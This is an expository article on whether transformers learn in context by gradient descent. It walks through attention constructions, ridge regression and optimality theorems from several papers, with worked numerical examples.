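# Do transformers learn in context by gradient descent? The hypothesis and its tests

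## In-context learning, gradient descent and what it means to equate them

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task better because its prompt contains examples of the task. The model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, stay the same during in-context learning. Gradient descent is the standard procedure for changing weights. It measures a model's error on some examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Since 2022, several research groups have proposed that a transformer learns from the examples in its prompt by running gradient descent, or something much like it, inside its forward pass, the single pass of computation that turns a prompt into a prediction.

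The proposal appeals to theorists because they understand gradient descent far better than in-context learning. If it holds, some trained networks also contain optimisers that nobody programmed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) describes trained transformers as mesa-optimizers, a term from AI safety research for learned systems that run their own optimisation process. The proposal comes in versions of very different strength, and it is easy to mistake evidence for a weak version for evidence for a strong one. Telling them apart requires some idea of what a transformer layer computes and what predictions gradient descent would produce.

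### A prompt with examples in it

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates in-context learning with the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a large language model continues with "dog". The two finished pairs are the demonstrations, and "chien" is the query, the new input whose label the model must predict. Nobody has fine-tuned the model for this task, that is, changed its weights by gradient descent on translation examples, and the prompt doesn't change the weights either.

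Some researchers use "in-context learning" more broadly, for any benefit a model draws from earlier text. The comparison with gradient descent concerns the narrower sense, learning from input-label pairs, because gradient descent also learns from such pairs.

The French example may not show learning. A model trained on web text has seen both languages many times, so the demonstrations may only indicate which familiar task to perform. Garg and colleagues raise this problem and avoid it by training a transformer from scratch on prompts made of numbers, where the labels in each prompt come from a newly drawn linear function. The model has to infer the function from the demonstrations to predict the query's label. Such regression-trained transformers are usually small and are trained only to learn in context. A pretrained language model is instead trained to predict the next token (a word or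 piece of a word) of natural text, and it learns in context without being explicitly trained to.

### Attention, with and without softmax

A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a vector $e_i$ and updates these vectors layer by layer. Most layers have two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. The demonstrations can therefore affect the query's prediction only through attention.

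An attention layer multiplies every token vector by learned matrices to obtain a key $k_i = W_K e_i$, a value $v_i = W_V e_i$ and a query vector $q_i = W_Q e_i$. (The query vector exists for every token; it shares only its name with the query at the end of the prompt.) To update token $j$, the layer takes the dot product of $q_j$ with each key, which gives one score $s_i = k_i^\top q_j$ per token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, $a_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_l e^{s_l}$, where the $e$ in the exponentials is the usual constant. The layer then adds up the values with these weights, multiplies the result by a further learned matrix $P$ and adds it to the token:

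$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

Practical models run several such computations, called heads, side by side in each layer.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. The update then permits a rearrangement on which most of the theory depends:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_i v_i \,(k_i^\top q_j) = e_j + P \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_j .$$

The sum in brackets is a matrix. If it runs over the demonstrations, it does not depend on the query, so the layer in effect builds a weight matrix from the prompt and applies it to the query vector. Softmax attention cannot be factored this way, because the weight of each value depends on all the scores.

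A small example shows how linear and softmax attention differ. Suppose two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) and values 1 and 3, and the query vector is (1, −1). The scores are 1 and 0. Linear attention returns 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1. Softmax converts the scores into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27 and returns about 1.54. Before the projection by $P$, a softmax head can only return a weighted average of its values, here between 1 and 3, while a linear head can return any number. Language models use softmax, so a theorem about linear attention needs further argument before it applies to them.

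### Gradient descent, least squares and ridge regression

Most of the precise work on the hypothesis concerns linear regression. Each demonstration pairs an input vector $x_i$ with a number $y_i$, and a linear model with weight vector $w$ predicts $w^\top x$. The squared loss over $N$ demonstrations, in the convention of von Oswald and colleagues, is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^N (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 ,$$

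and one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N (w^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_i .$$

Each demonstration contributes its input, multiplied by the current error on it. A demonstration that the model already fits contributes nothing.

Least squares solves directly for the weights that minimise the loss, instead of taking gradient steps. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$, these weights are $(X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$, provided that the demonstrations determine them. If there are fewer demonstrations than input dimensions, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the usual convention is to choose the shortest. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, minimising $\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$, which gives $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context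 Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses this form, which adds the penalty to the summed squared error rather than to the average used in $L$.

An example prompt has two demonstrations, $x = (1, 0)$ with $y = 1$ and $x = (1, 1)$ with $y = 3$, and the query $(1, -1)$. Gradient descent starts from zero weights with step size 0.6. The initial errors are −1 and −3, so the average gradient is (−2, −1.5) and the first step gives weights (1.2, 0.9). At these weights the errors are 0.2 and −0.9, and the second step adds (0.21, 0.27) to the weights.

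| Method | Weights | Prediction for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.3 |
| Two gradient steps | (1.41, 1.17) | 0.24 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Least squares | (1, 2) | −1 |

A transformer's answer to this prompt can thus be evidence about the method it uses. One gradient step differs from the exact solutions at any positive step size, because a single step of size $\eta$ from zero predicts $\eta/2$, which is always positive. The prediction of 0.3 also connects gradient descent to attention, since it is 0.6/2 times the output of 1 that linear attention gave above, with the demonstrations' inputs as keys and their labels as values. The weight constructions that made the hypothesis precise started from this correspondence.

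Gradient descent eventually reaches −1, but slowly. It predicts about −0.52 after ten steps and about −0.86 after twenty. The loss curves about seven times as sharply in one direction as in the other, so a step size small enough for the steep direction makes little progress along the shallow one. Preconditioned gradient descent corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix before each step. If that matrix is the inverse of $X^\top X / N$ and the step size is 1, a single step gives exactly the least-squares solution. The main computation is then finding the inverse, which Newton iteration does by repeatedly refining an estimate. This takes far fewer iterations than plain gradient descent.

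A model's predictions may not be enough to identify its method, for two reasons. First, different methods can agree on a particular prompt, as ridge regression and least squares do when both predict 1 for the query (1, 0), so a fair test averages over many prompts. Second, a long run of gradient descent, a Newton iteration and a closed-form solver all end at the same number, so a prediction of −1 doesn't show which of them produced it.

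### Ridge regression as Bayesian inference

Ridge regression has a second justification, and it changes what agreement with ridge can prove. Suppose that nature draws the weights of each task from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ in every direction, and that each label equals $w^\top x_i$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of $w$ by the probability of the observed labels. In logarithms, up to a constant,

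$$-\log p(w \mid \text{demonstrations}) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2} \|w\|^2 .$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by $2\sigma^2$ gives the ridge objective with penalty $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, so the ridge weights are the most probable weights given the demonstrations. Because the expression is quadratic in $w$, the posterior is Gaussian and its peak is also its mean. Ridge regression with this penalty therefore returns the posterior mean. The penalty of 1 in the example suits tasks where the noise and the weights have equal variance. As the noise variance goes to zero, so does the penalty, and ridge regression becomes least squares.

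The posterior mean also minimises expected squared error, which is the loss used to train a transformer on regression tasks. Any predictor with enough capacity, trained well on such tasks, should therefore come close to ridge regression on prompts like those it trained on, whatever procedure it uses internally. A match with ridge regression or least squares is good evidence that training succeeded, but much weaker evidence about which procedure the transformer uses.

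The vision neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, and they help to separate these questions. The computational level covers what function the system computes and why that function suits its task. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and its intermediate quantities, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For example, "the transformer outputs the posterior mean" is a computational description, and "it starts from zero and takes repeated gradient steps" is an algorithmic one. An implementational account would name the layers and heads that hold the running errors. Akyürek and colleagues use the first two levels to separate their comparison of predictions from their search for intermediate quantities in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to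 its output. Gradient descent is a procedure, so the hypothesis appears to be algorithmic, though researchers dispute whether the account really operates at that level.

### Four claims behind one slogan

"Transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean several things, depending on which transformers it covers and which weights the gradient descent is supposed to change. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, contrast two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the equivalence holds for any weights produced by pretraining on unlabelled data and for any well-defined task. They concede that the second may be worded too strongly, but they fairly object that what a transformer can compute is weak evidence of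 what language models actually compute.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, distinguish two uses of "gradient descent" by which model is updated. In the regression literature, the updated model is a shallow function, usually a linear model, and the gradient is the error times the input. In work on language models, it may be the transformer itself, in which case the gradient runs through every layer and has no simple form. They conclude that the two uses are incompatible. Combining this distinction with the one between weights written by hand and weights found by training gives four claims.

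The *existence claim* is that some choice of weights makes a transformer's forward pass carry out gradient descent on the demonstrations. A proof is enough to settle this claim. Akyürek and colleagues proved a version of it for full transformer layers with MLPs, and in parallel von Oswald and colleagues found a simpler version that needs only one linear attention layer per step. Akyürek and colleagues also constructed transformer weights that perform ridge regression, so the existence of gradient-descent weights is not by itself a reason to expect a trained model to have them.

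The *regression claim* is that transformers trained on regression arrive at such weights on their own. Von Oswald and colleagues make a strong version of this claim for small attention-only models, whose trained weights they compare with the hand-built ones. Akyürek and colleagues make a looser claim, that trained transformers come to resemble different standard methods, including gradient descent, depending on their depth and the noise in the data. The looser version has gained ground. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) reports the common view in the field, that transformers implement some learning procedure, with preconditioned gradient descent and Newton-type methods among the candidates. That view is easier to defend than the claim that they learn by gradient descent, but harder to refute, since nearly any good predictor resembles some learning procedure.

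According to the *implicit-model claim*, pretrained language models do the same on an implicit linear model, a small linear model that exists only in their activations. Von Oswald and colleagues state their formal hypothesis for transformers trained on "auto-regressive tasks", meaning prediction of the next element of a sequence, so it already covers this claim. They also expect the in-context learning of language models to emerge through similar mechanisms. However, their experiments did not include a language model, and they expect their results on linear attention to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". Akyürek and colleagues speak of "some instances" of in-context learning and leave language models to future work, so the claim is a conjecture in both papers.

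The *fine-tuning claim*, made by Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, concerns the weights of the language model itself. The claim is that demonstrations in the prompt act on the model as fine-tuning on them would. Starting from the rearranged formula for linear attention, Dai and colleagues split the matrix $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ into a part from the query's own tokens and a part from the demonstrations. They interpret the first part as the initial weights and the second as an update to them, and they call the demonstrations' values "meta-gradients".

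The algebra is correct, but it holds for every linear attention layer, including one with random weights. In a real gradient step, each term contains the current error on an example and shrinks as the fit improves. The rearrangement doesn't guarantee that the values encode an error or that the added matrix lowers any loss. The claim by Dai and colleagues therefore depends on their experiments, which compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning in two GPT models. Deutch and colleagues later re-examined that comparison.

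Shen and colleagues state the fine-tuning claim as an equation in which, for all demonstrations and queries, the original model's output on the demonstrations followed by the query equals the updated model's output on the query alone. For the implicit-model claim, they keep the equation but let only a sub-model's weights change. They call this relation algorithmic equivalence, although it compares only outputs, so two quite different procedures could satisfy it.

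A later line of work satisfies a weaker version of this equation exactly, and by construction. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a token without the demonstrations and $a'$ the output with them. Then the changed matrix

$$W' = W + \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

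satisfies $W'a = Wa'$, so the MLP with the changed weights and no demonstrations computes exactly what the unchanged MLP computes with them. Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit because the hardware never performs it. They also write the changes that accumulate as the prompt grows as steps of gradient descent, and they are candid about how little that form establishes: any sequence of weight changes can take it, given a loss function chosen to fit. For linear attention with suitably chosen weights they do recover a true gradient step on the squared loss, which brings them back to the existence claim.

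This equivalence is far from ordinary fine-tuning. The vector $a$ in the formula belongs to one particular token, so each token requires its own $W'$, whereas fine-tuning on the two demonstrations of the worked example would produce one set of weights for every query. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the architectures of the Llama and Gemma language models, but its updates also depend on the token, and a user would have to recompute them at every step of the output.

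## Proofs by construction: attention weights that perform gradient descent

Proving the existence claim takes only one suitable set of attention weights, and von Oswald and colleagues give one. The worked example came close, since the output of linear attention differed from the prediction after one gradient step only by a constant factor. A full construction must also handle gradient descent that starts from nonzero weights, and it must leave the tokens in a form that lets another layer take the next step.

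### Updating the labels instead of the weights

Gradient descent changes a model's weights, but attention can only change tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues get around this by moving the change from the weights to the labels. Let the linear model predict $Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix so that labels may have several entries. (With a single number as label, $W$ is the weight vector $w$ written as a row.) One gradient step changes $W$ by

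$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N (W x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top ,$$

and the error on demonstration $i$ after the step is

$$(W + \Delta W)\, x_i - y_i = W x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i) .$$

The new weights with the old labels give the same errors as the old weights with the new labels $y_i - \Delta W x_i$. A layer can therefore carry out the gradient descent step by subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from each label.

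Proposition 1 of their paper is that one linear attention layer with one head can do this. Each demonstration occupies one token, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, with the input stacked on the label. The matrices, in blocks that match this split, are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $W_0$ holds the starting weights of the linear model. The key and query matrices keep the input and blank out the label, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix turns token $i$ into $(0,\ W_0 x_i - y_i)$, which is the model's current error on that demonstration. With these matrices, linear attention leaves the input part of every token as it was and changes the label part to

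$$y_j + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N (W_0 x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top x_j = y_j - \Delta W x_j .$$

The same update applies to the query token, which starts as $(x, -W_0 x)$. Its label entry becomes $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x$, and the model's final output matrix flips the sign to give the prediction after one gradient step. The construction chooses $W_V$ so that the values are prediction errors, which is not guaranteed in Dai and colleagues' rearrangement.

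The layer also replaces the label entry of each demonstration with the residual, the part of the label that the updated model does not predict. A second layer with the same matrices uses these residuals to take a second gradient step, so $K$ such layers take $K$ steps.

In the worked example, $W_0$ is zero and $\eta/N$ is 0.3. The first input, (1, 0), has a dot product of 1 with both itself and the second input, (1, 1). The second input's dot product with itself is 2. The first layer therefore lowers the first label by 0.3 × (1 × 1 + 3 × 1) = 1.2 and the second by 0.3 × (1 × 1 + 3 × 2) = 2.1. The query (1, −1) has dot products of 1 and 0 with the two inputs, so only the first demonstration affects it directly.

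| Label entry of | At the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1 | −0.2 | −0.41 |
| Second demonstration | 3 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Query | 0 | −0.3 | −0.24 |
| Prediction (query entry with its sign changed) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

The predictions match those of one and two gradient steps, but no token contains the corresponding weight vectors, (1.2, 0.9) and (1.41, 1.17). A search of this network's activations for a fitted weight vector would therefore find none, even though the network runs gradient descent exactly.

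The matrices are not unique. Only the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output, and a scalar factor can move from one product to the other without changing the output. A comparison with trained weights therefore has to correct for scale first.

A small change to the same layer, which von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, speeds up the descent. If $W_V$ also passes the input through and $P$ multiplies that part by $-\gamma$, each input becomes $x_j - \gamma X^\top X x_j$ while its label takes the gradient step. This shrinks the inputs most along the directions where the loss curves most steeply, so it acts as a rough preconditioner, and the layer still needs only one head. In the example, $\gamma = 0.1$ lowers the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature from about 6.9 to about 4.0, so later steps make faster progress along the shallow direction.

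### Learned features and separate tokens

Gradient descent on a linear model of the raw inputs could explain little of what language models do in context, as von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge. Their Proposition 2 puts an MLP in front of the attention layer. If the MLP replaces each input $x_i$ with features $m(x_i)$ and leaves the label alone, the attention layer takes a gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^N \|W m(x_i) - y_i\|^2 .$$

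Suppose the labels are the squares of one-dimensional inputs. No linear function of $x$ fits them, but an MLP that maps $x$ to $(x, x^2)$ makes the task linear. The transformer's weights fix this feature map for every prompt, and the demonstrations determine only the linear map applied to the features. The construction therefore covers families of tasks that share useful features. It also requires the MLP to leave the label entries unchanged, although an MLP in a real transformer acts on the whole token. The simplest way to get several gradient descent steps is to drop every MLP after the first. Von Oswald and colleagues leave open what happens when later MLPs change the features or labels between steps.

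With starting weights of zero, one such block predicts $\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i\, m(x_i)^\top m(x)$, the sum of the labels weighted by the similarity of each demonstration to the query. Statisticians have long used predictors of this form, called kernel smoothers. For a single layer, "one step of gradient descent" and "a similarity-weighted sum of labels" describe the same computation, so no experiment on that layer could distinguish between them. The descriptions differ from the second layer on, because the first layer has already subtracted its predictions from the labels that the second layer uses.

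Proposition 1 also assumes that each input arrives in the same token as its label. In text they arrive separately, as when "maison" is followed by "house". Proposition 3 adds a preliminary attention layer that joins them. Every token carries a position code, a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The layer uses these codes as keys and the code of the next position as each token's query, so the score is 1 for the next token and 0 for all others. The next token's value contains its label minus the position code of the attending token. Adding this value replaces the attending token's position code with the label, so $(x_j, \text{position})$ becomes $(x_j, y_j)$. The old label tokens also pick up the input that follows them, and further heads have to blank these tokens out.

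Von Oswald and colleagues state the proposition for both softmax and linear attention. Softmax gives some weight to every token even when the scores are 1 and 0, so the scores need a large multiplier for the layer to copy with little contribution from the tokens scored 0. The layer also attends to later tokens, which language models cannot do.

### Gradient descent and ridge regression from elementary operations

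Akyürek and colleagues start from an architecture much closer to a language model, with softmax attention, MLPs and a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Inputs and labels come in separate tokens. The proof works like a small programming language. It defines four operations and shows that a single transformer layer can perform each of them:

- *move* copies some entries of an earlier token into a later one;
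- *multiply* multiplies two matrices or vectors stored in the same token;
- *divide* divides some entries of a token by another entry;
- *affine* adds up linear functions of a token's entries and a constant.

Attention does the copying. Position codes multiplied by a large constant push the softmax towards a weight of one on the chosen token and zero elsewhere. Multiplication is harder, because an MLP applies a fixed curve to sums of its inputs and has no built-in product. Their construction uses the curve known as GeLU, which for small inputs is close to $x/2$ plus a multiple of $x^2$. In the combination

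$$\text{GeLU}(a+b) - \text{GeLU}(a) - \text{GeLU}(b) \approx \sqrt{2/\pi}\; ab$$

the linear parts cancel and the squares leave only the product. The layer scales the numbers down before the curve and up again afterwards to keep the error small. The affine operation needs the curve out of the way instead, and adding a large constant to the input achieves that, because GeLU is almost a straight line there.

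A gradient step on one demonstration is then a program of nine operations. A move copies $x_1$ into the token of its label $y_1$. Two affine operations compute the prediction $w^\top x_1$ and subtract $y_1$, and a multiplication forms the error times $x_1$. Three more affine operations write the starting weights, add the term for the ridge penalty and produce the new weights $w'$. A second move copies $w'$ to the token of the next input, and a second multiplication gives the prediction $w'^\top x_2$. Since the program stores only a few vectors of length $d$, the token vectors need a width proportional to $d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

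This is gradient descent on one demonstration at a time, whereas the procedure of Proposition 1 averages over all the demonstrations in each step. The result depends on their order. With no penalty and a rate of 0.6 per demonstration, one pass through the worked example predicts 0.6 for the query, and a pass in reverse order predicts −0.48. The depth grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. A prompt with 40 of them would need more than two hundred layers, but the transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained on prompts of that length had at most 16, so those models cannot have been running this program step by step.

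Their second theorem covers ridge regression in closed form. The difficulty is the inverse of $X^\top X + \lambda I$. It can be built up one demonstration at a time from $I/\lambda$, the inverse when there are no demonstrations, with the Sherman–Morrison formula:

$$(A + x x^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1} x\, x^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1} x} .$$

In the example with penalty 1, the inverse starts as the identity matrix. The first demonstration changes its top-left entry from 1 to 0.5, and the second gives

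$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this by $X^\top y = (4, 3)$ gives the weights (1, 1), matching the earlier ridge regression result. Processing each demonstration again takes a constant number of layers, but the token vectors must now hold a $d \times d$ matrix, so their width grows with $d^2$. The extra width allows an exact answer after one pass through the demonstrations, when gradient descent would not yet have converged.

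Both programs write the fitted weights explicitly into the activations. Akyürek and colleagues later search for such weights in trained networks, a search motivated by their constructions but not by Proposition 1.

### More algorithms, and a choice among them

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the list of methods and gives error bounds for them. In its construction, each token contains the demonstration's input and label, a copy of the current weights $\hat w$, and a flag that distinguishes demonstrations from the query. Instead of softmax, the attention layer uses a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and divides the result by the number of tokens.

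The ReLU lets a layer perform gradient descent on losses other than the squared loss. The gradient of any loss on a linear model is a sum of inputs $x_i$, each multiplied by a number that depends on the prediction $\hat w^\top x_i$ and the label $y_i$. Since the query can contain $\hat w$ and the keys can contain the inputs and labels, the score can be any linear function of prediction and label. A few heads can then produce the number by adding ReLUs of such scores. For the squared loss, the number is the error, which equals ReLU(prediction − label) − ReLU(label − prediction), so two heads compute it exactly. For logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no labels, the number follows a smooth curve that the heads can only approximate, and a closer approximation needs more heads.

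One layer takes one gradient step, and $L$ steps need $L + 1$ layers, the last of which makes the prediction. For convex losses, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in, the small errors of the layers add up only in proportion to $L$. Bai and colleagues can therefore state how many layers suffice for a given accuracy. For ridge regression it is

$$L = \lceil 2\kappa \log(B_x B_w / 2\varepsilon) \rceil + 1 ,$$

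where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error in the prediction, $B_x$ bounds the length of the inputs, $B_w$ is at least twice the length of the ridge weights, and $\kappa$ is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss with its penalty. Halving the error adds a fixed number of layers. The constant can still be large. For the worked example with penalty 1 and an allowed error of 0.01, the formula gives 29 layers, and for least squares it gives 80, to fit two weights to two demonstrations. These are guarantees, so fewer layers may do, but they show the cost of spending a layer on each plain gradient step. Researchers have also written down weights for the faster Newton iterations.

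Bai and colleagues also construct transformers for the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. The MLP shrinks the weights after each gradient step. Their constructions extend to gradient descent on two-layer neural networks, but with much weaker guarantees, because the transformer's errors can compound exponentially across its layers.

A transformer large enough to implement several of these methods can also choose between them, and Bai and colleagues construct two ways of doing so. In the one they call post-ICL validation, the transformer splits the demonstrations into two groups and runs several methods on the first, such as ridge regression with different penalties. Three further layers measure how well each result predicts the labels in the second group, then output a blend of the results that come close to the best. This helps when the noise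 level varies between prompts, because the best penalty depends on it. For a known list of possible noise levels, Bai and colleagues prove that the transformer's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of demonstrations and the input dimension grow.

The alternative, pre-ICL testing, inspects the prompt before fitting anything. An attention layer with six heads computes the fraction of labels that are 0 or 1 (labels very close to either value count partially). The transformer then runs logistic regression if all the labels are 0 or 1, and least squares if they vary continuously.

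Their experiments suggest that trained transformers behave as if they made such choices. A single model trained on a mixture of two noise levels came close to ridge regression with the right penalty for each level, and another trained on both regression and classification came close to the best standard method for each task. Models trained on only one task did worse on the other. These comparisons cover only predictions, so they do not show whether a trained model holds back some demonstrations for validation.

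### What the proofs assume

The constructions idealise different parts of a transformer, and the worked example shows how much some of the idealisations matter.

| | von Oswald and colleagues | Akyürek and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Linear | Softmax, pushed to select single tokens | ReLU, divided by the number of tokens |
| Mask | None, but the query token supplies no key or value | Causal | None in the main proofs |
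| Tokens | Input and label together, or apart with a copying layer | Input and label apart | Input and label together, with a flag for demonstrations |
| One layer performs | A gradient step on all demonstrations | One operation of a longer program | A gradient step on all demonstrations |
| Width | About $d$ | Proportional to $d$ for gradient descent, $d^2$ for ridge | Proportional to $d$ |
| Fitted weights | Not stored | Stored in the tokens | Stored in every token |

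**No softmax.** Von Oswald and colleagues argue that two softmax heads can stand in for one linear head. For small scores $e^s$ is close to $1 + s$, so a softmax head returns roughly the linear result plus an offset, and a second head can subtract the offset. The argument treats the normalising factors of the two heads as equal, which they need not be. If the second head uses the scores of the first with their signs reversed, the difference between the heads is approximately

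$$\frac{2}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N v_i (s_i - \bar s) ,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score. This is the linear result only if the scores average zero. They nearly do when the inputs are spread evenly around zero, as in many regression experiments. In the worked example they do not, and the pair of heads returns a multiple of −1 where linear attention returns the same multiple of 1.

The matrix $P$ in Proposition 1 contains $\eta/N$, so it gives the intended step size only for prompts with $N$ demonstrations. If each of the two demonstrations in the example occurred three times, the sum in the layer would triple and the effective step size would rise from 0.6 to 1.8. Gradient descent on this loss diverges above about 1.53. Bai and colleagues avoid the dependence on length by dividing by the number of tokens, but their step size still has to suit the curvature of the loss, so their theorems assume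 known bounds on it.

The first layer of Proposition 1 works under a causal mask, because the query comes last and can attend to every demonstration, but the second layer does not. Under a mask the first demonstration cannot attend to the second, so its label falls only to 0.7 instead of −0.2. The two-layer prediction then becomes 0.51 instead of 0.24, even if the query token is left out of its own sum. Letting the query token supply a key and a value also makes the prediction wrong. Von Oswald and colleagues note that this is harmless when the starting weights are zero, but that holds only for the first layer. In the second, the query's label entry is no longer zero, and without a mask the prediction would be 0.06. Bai and colleagues state that many of their results extend to masked models.

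The construction of Akyürek and colleagues avoids most of these problems, since it uses softmax, a causal mask and separate tokens from the start. But its depth grows with the prompt, and it needs very large constants to put the softmax and GeLU into the required regime. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether training would ever produce such weights. Shen and colleagues also object to hand-built weights in general, because the weights of language models are not nearly as sparse.

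These proofs all show that a transformer can implement gradient descent, but they leave open which algorithm it learns in training. Bai and colleagues also prove that if a transformer of the right size has the lowest possible average loss on enough training prompts, it will predict nearly as well on new prompts as the best linear model for each. But they assume that training finds weights with that loss. Their guarantee also covers only prediction error, so any weights that predict equally well satisfy it, whether or not they implement gradient descent.

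## Theorems about which solution training reaches

Whether training finds gradient-descent weights depends on which weights minimize the training loss and whether the training procedure reaches them. For one layer of linear attention, mathematicians have answered both questions under strong assumptions. Nearly all of their theorems concern transformers trained on random regression tasks with a squared-error loss. Language models are trained with a different loss, so these results bear on the regression claim but provide little direct evidence about the implicit-model claim.

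### The best single step

Suppose that the $N$ inputs, the query $x$ and the task weights $w$ are vectors of length $d$ whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each label is $y_i = w^\top x_i$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A linear attention layer of the kind constructed by von Oswald and colleagues, starting from zero weights, predicts

$$\hat y = a \sum_{i=1}^N y_i\, x_i^\top x .$$

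This is one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta = aN$, and only the number $a$ remains to be chosen.

The layer in effect uses a linear model with weights $a X^\top y$. Because the query is standard Gaussian, the expected squared error (leaving aside the noise in the query's own label) is the average squared distance between these weights and the true ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a X^\top y - w\|^2 = a^2\, \mathbb{E}\,\|X^\top y\|^2 - 2a\, \mathbb{E}\,[w^\top X^\top y] + d .$$

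Each demonstration contributes $d$ on average to the middle expectation, which is therefore $Nd$. For the first expectation, $X^\top y$ equals $X^\top X w$ plus a noise term, and the noise term adds $\sigma^2 N d$. The rest depends on the average of $(X^\top X)^2$, which is a sum of products $x_i x_i^\top x_j x_j^\top$. The $N(N-1)$ products of two different demonstrations each average to the identity matrix. The $N$ products of a demonstration with itself each average to $d+2$ times the identity, because they contain fourth powers of Gaussian variables. The total is $N(N+d+1)$ times the identity, so

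$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X^\top y\|^2 = Nd\,(N + d + 1 + \sigma^2) .$$

The error is now a quadratic function of $a$. Its minimum is at

$$a = \frac{1}{N + d + 1 + \sigma^2}, \qquad \text{where the error is} \quad d\;\frac{d + 1 + \sigma^2}{N + d + 1 + \sigma^2} .$$

A model that always predicts zero has error $d$, so the last fraction is the share of the initial error that remains. With 40 demonstrations, 20 dimensions and no noise, it is 21/61, or about 34%. Least squares would have zero error, since 40 noiseless demonstrations determine 20 weights exactly. For tasks the size of the worked example, with two demonstrations in two dimensions and no noise, the best $a$ is 0.2. A layer with the lowest loss on such tasks would predict 0.2 for the example's query, whereas the step size of 0.6 gave 0.3.

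This calculation assumed that the layer takes a gradient step and only tuned its size. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, remove that assumption. They let the key, query, value and output weights of a one-layer, one-head linear transformer take any values, and prove that every choice with the lowest loss makes the prediction above. Their formula for the step size is a ratio of two expectations,

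$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat w^\top X^\top y]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|X^\top y\|^2} ,$$

where $\hat w$ is the ridge regression solution with penalty $\sigma^2$. Since $\hat w$ is the posterior mean of $w$, the numerator equals $\mathbb{E}[w^\top X^\top y] = Nd$, and the ratio reduces to $1/(N+d+1+\sigma^2)$.

Their proof also explains why the layer cannot compute ridge regression, the best predictor overall. The loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's effective weights and the ridge weights $\hat w$. Computing $\hat w$ requires the inverse of $X^\top X + \sigma^2 I$, but the effective weights can only be sums of products of two token entries. Mahankali and colleagues show that, for every choice of the layer's parameters, the effective weights have the same average dot product with $\hat w$ as with $a X^\top y$. Replacing $\hat w$ with $a X^\top y$ in the squared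 distance therefore changes the loss only by a constant. The layer can produce $a X^\top y$ exactly, and doing so minimizes the loss.

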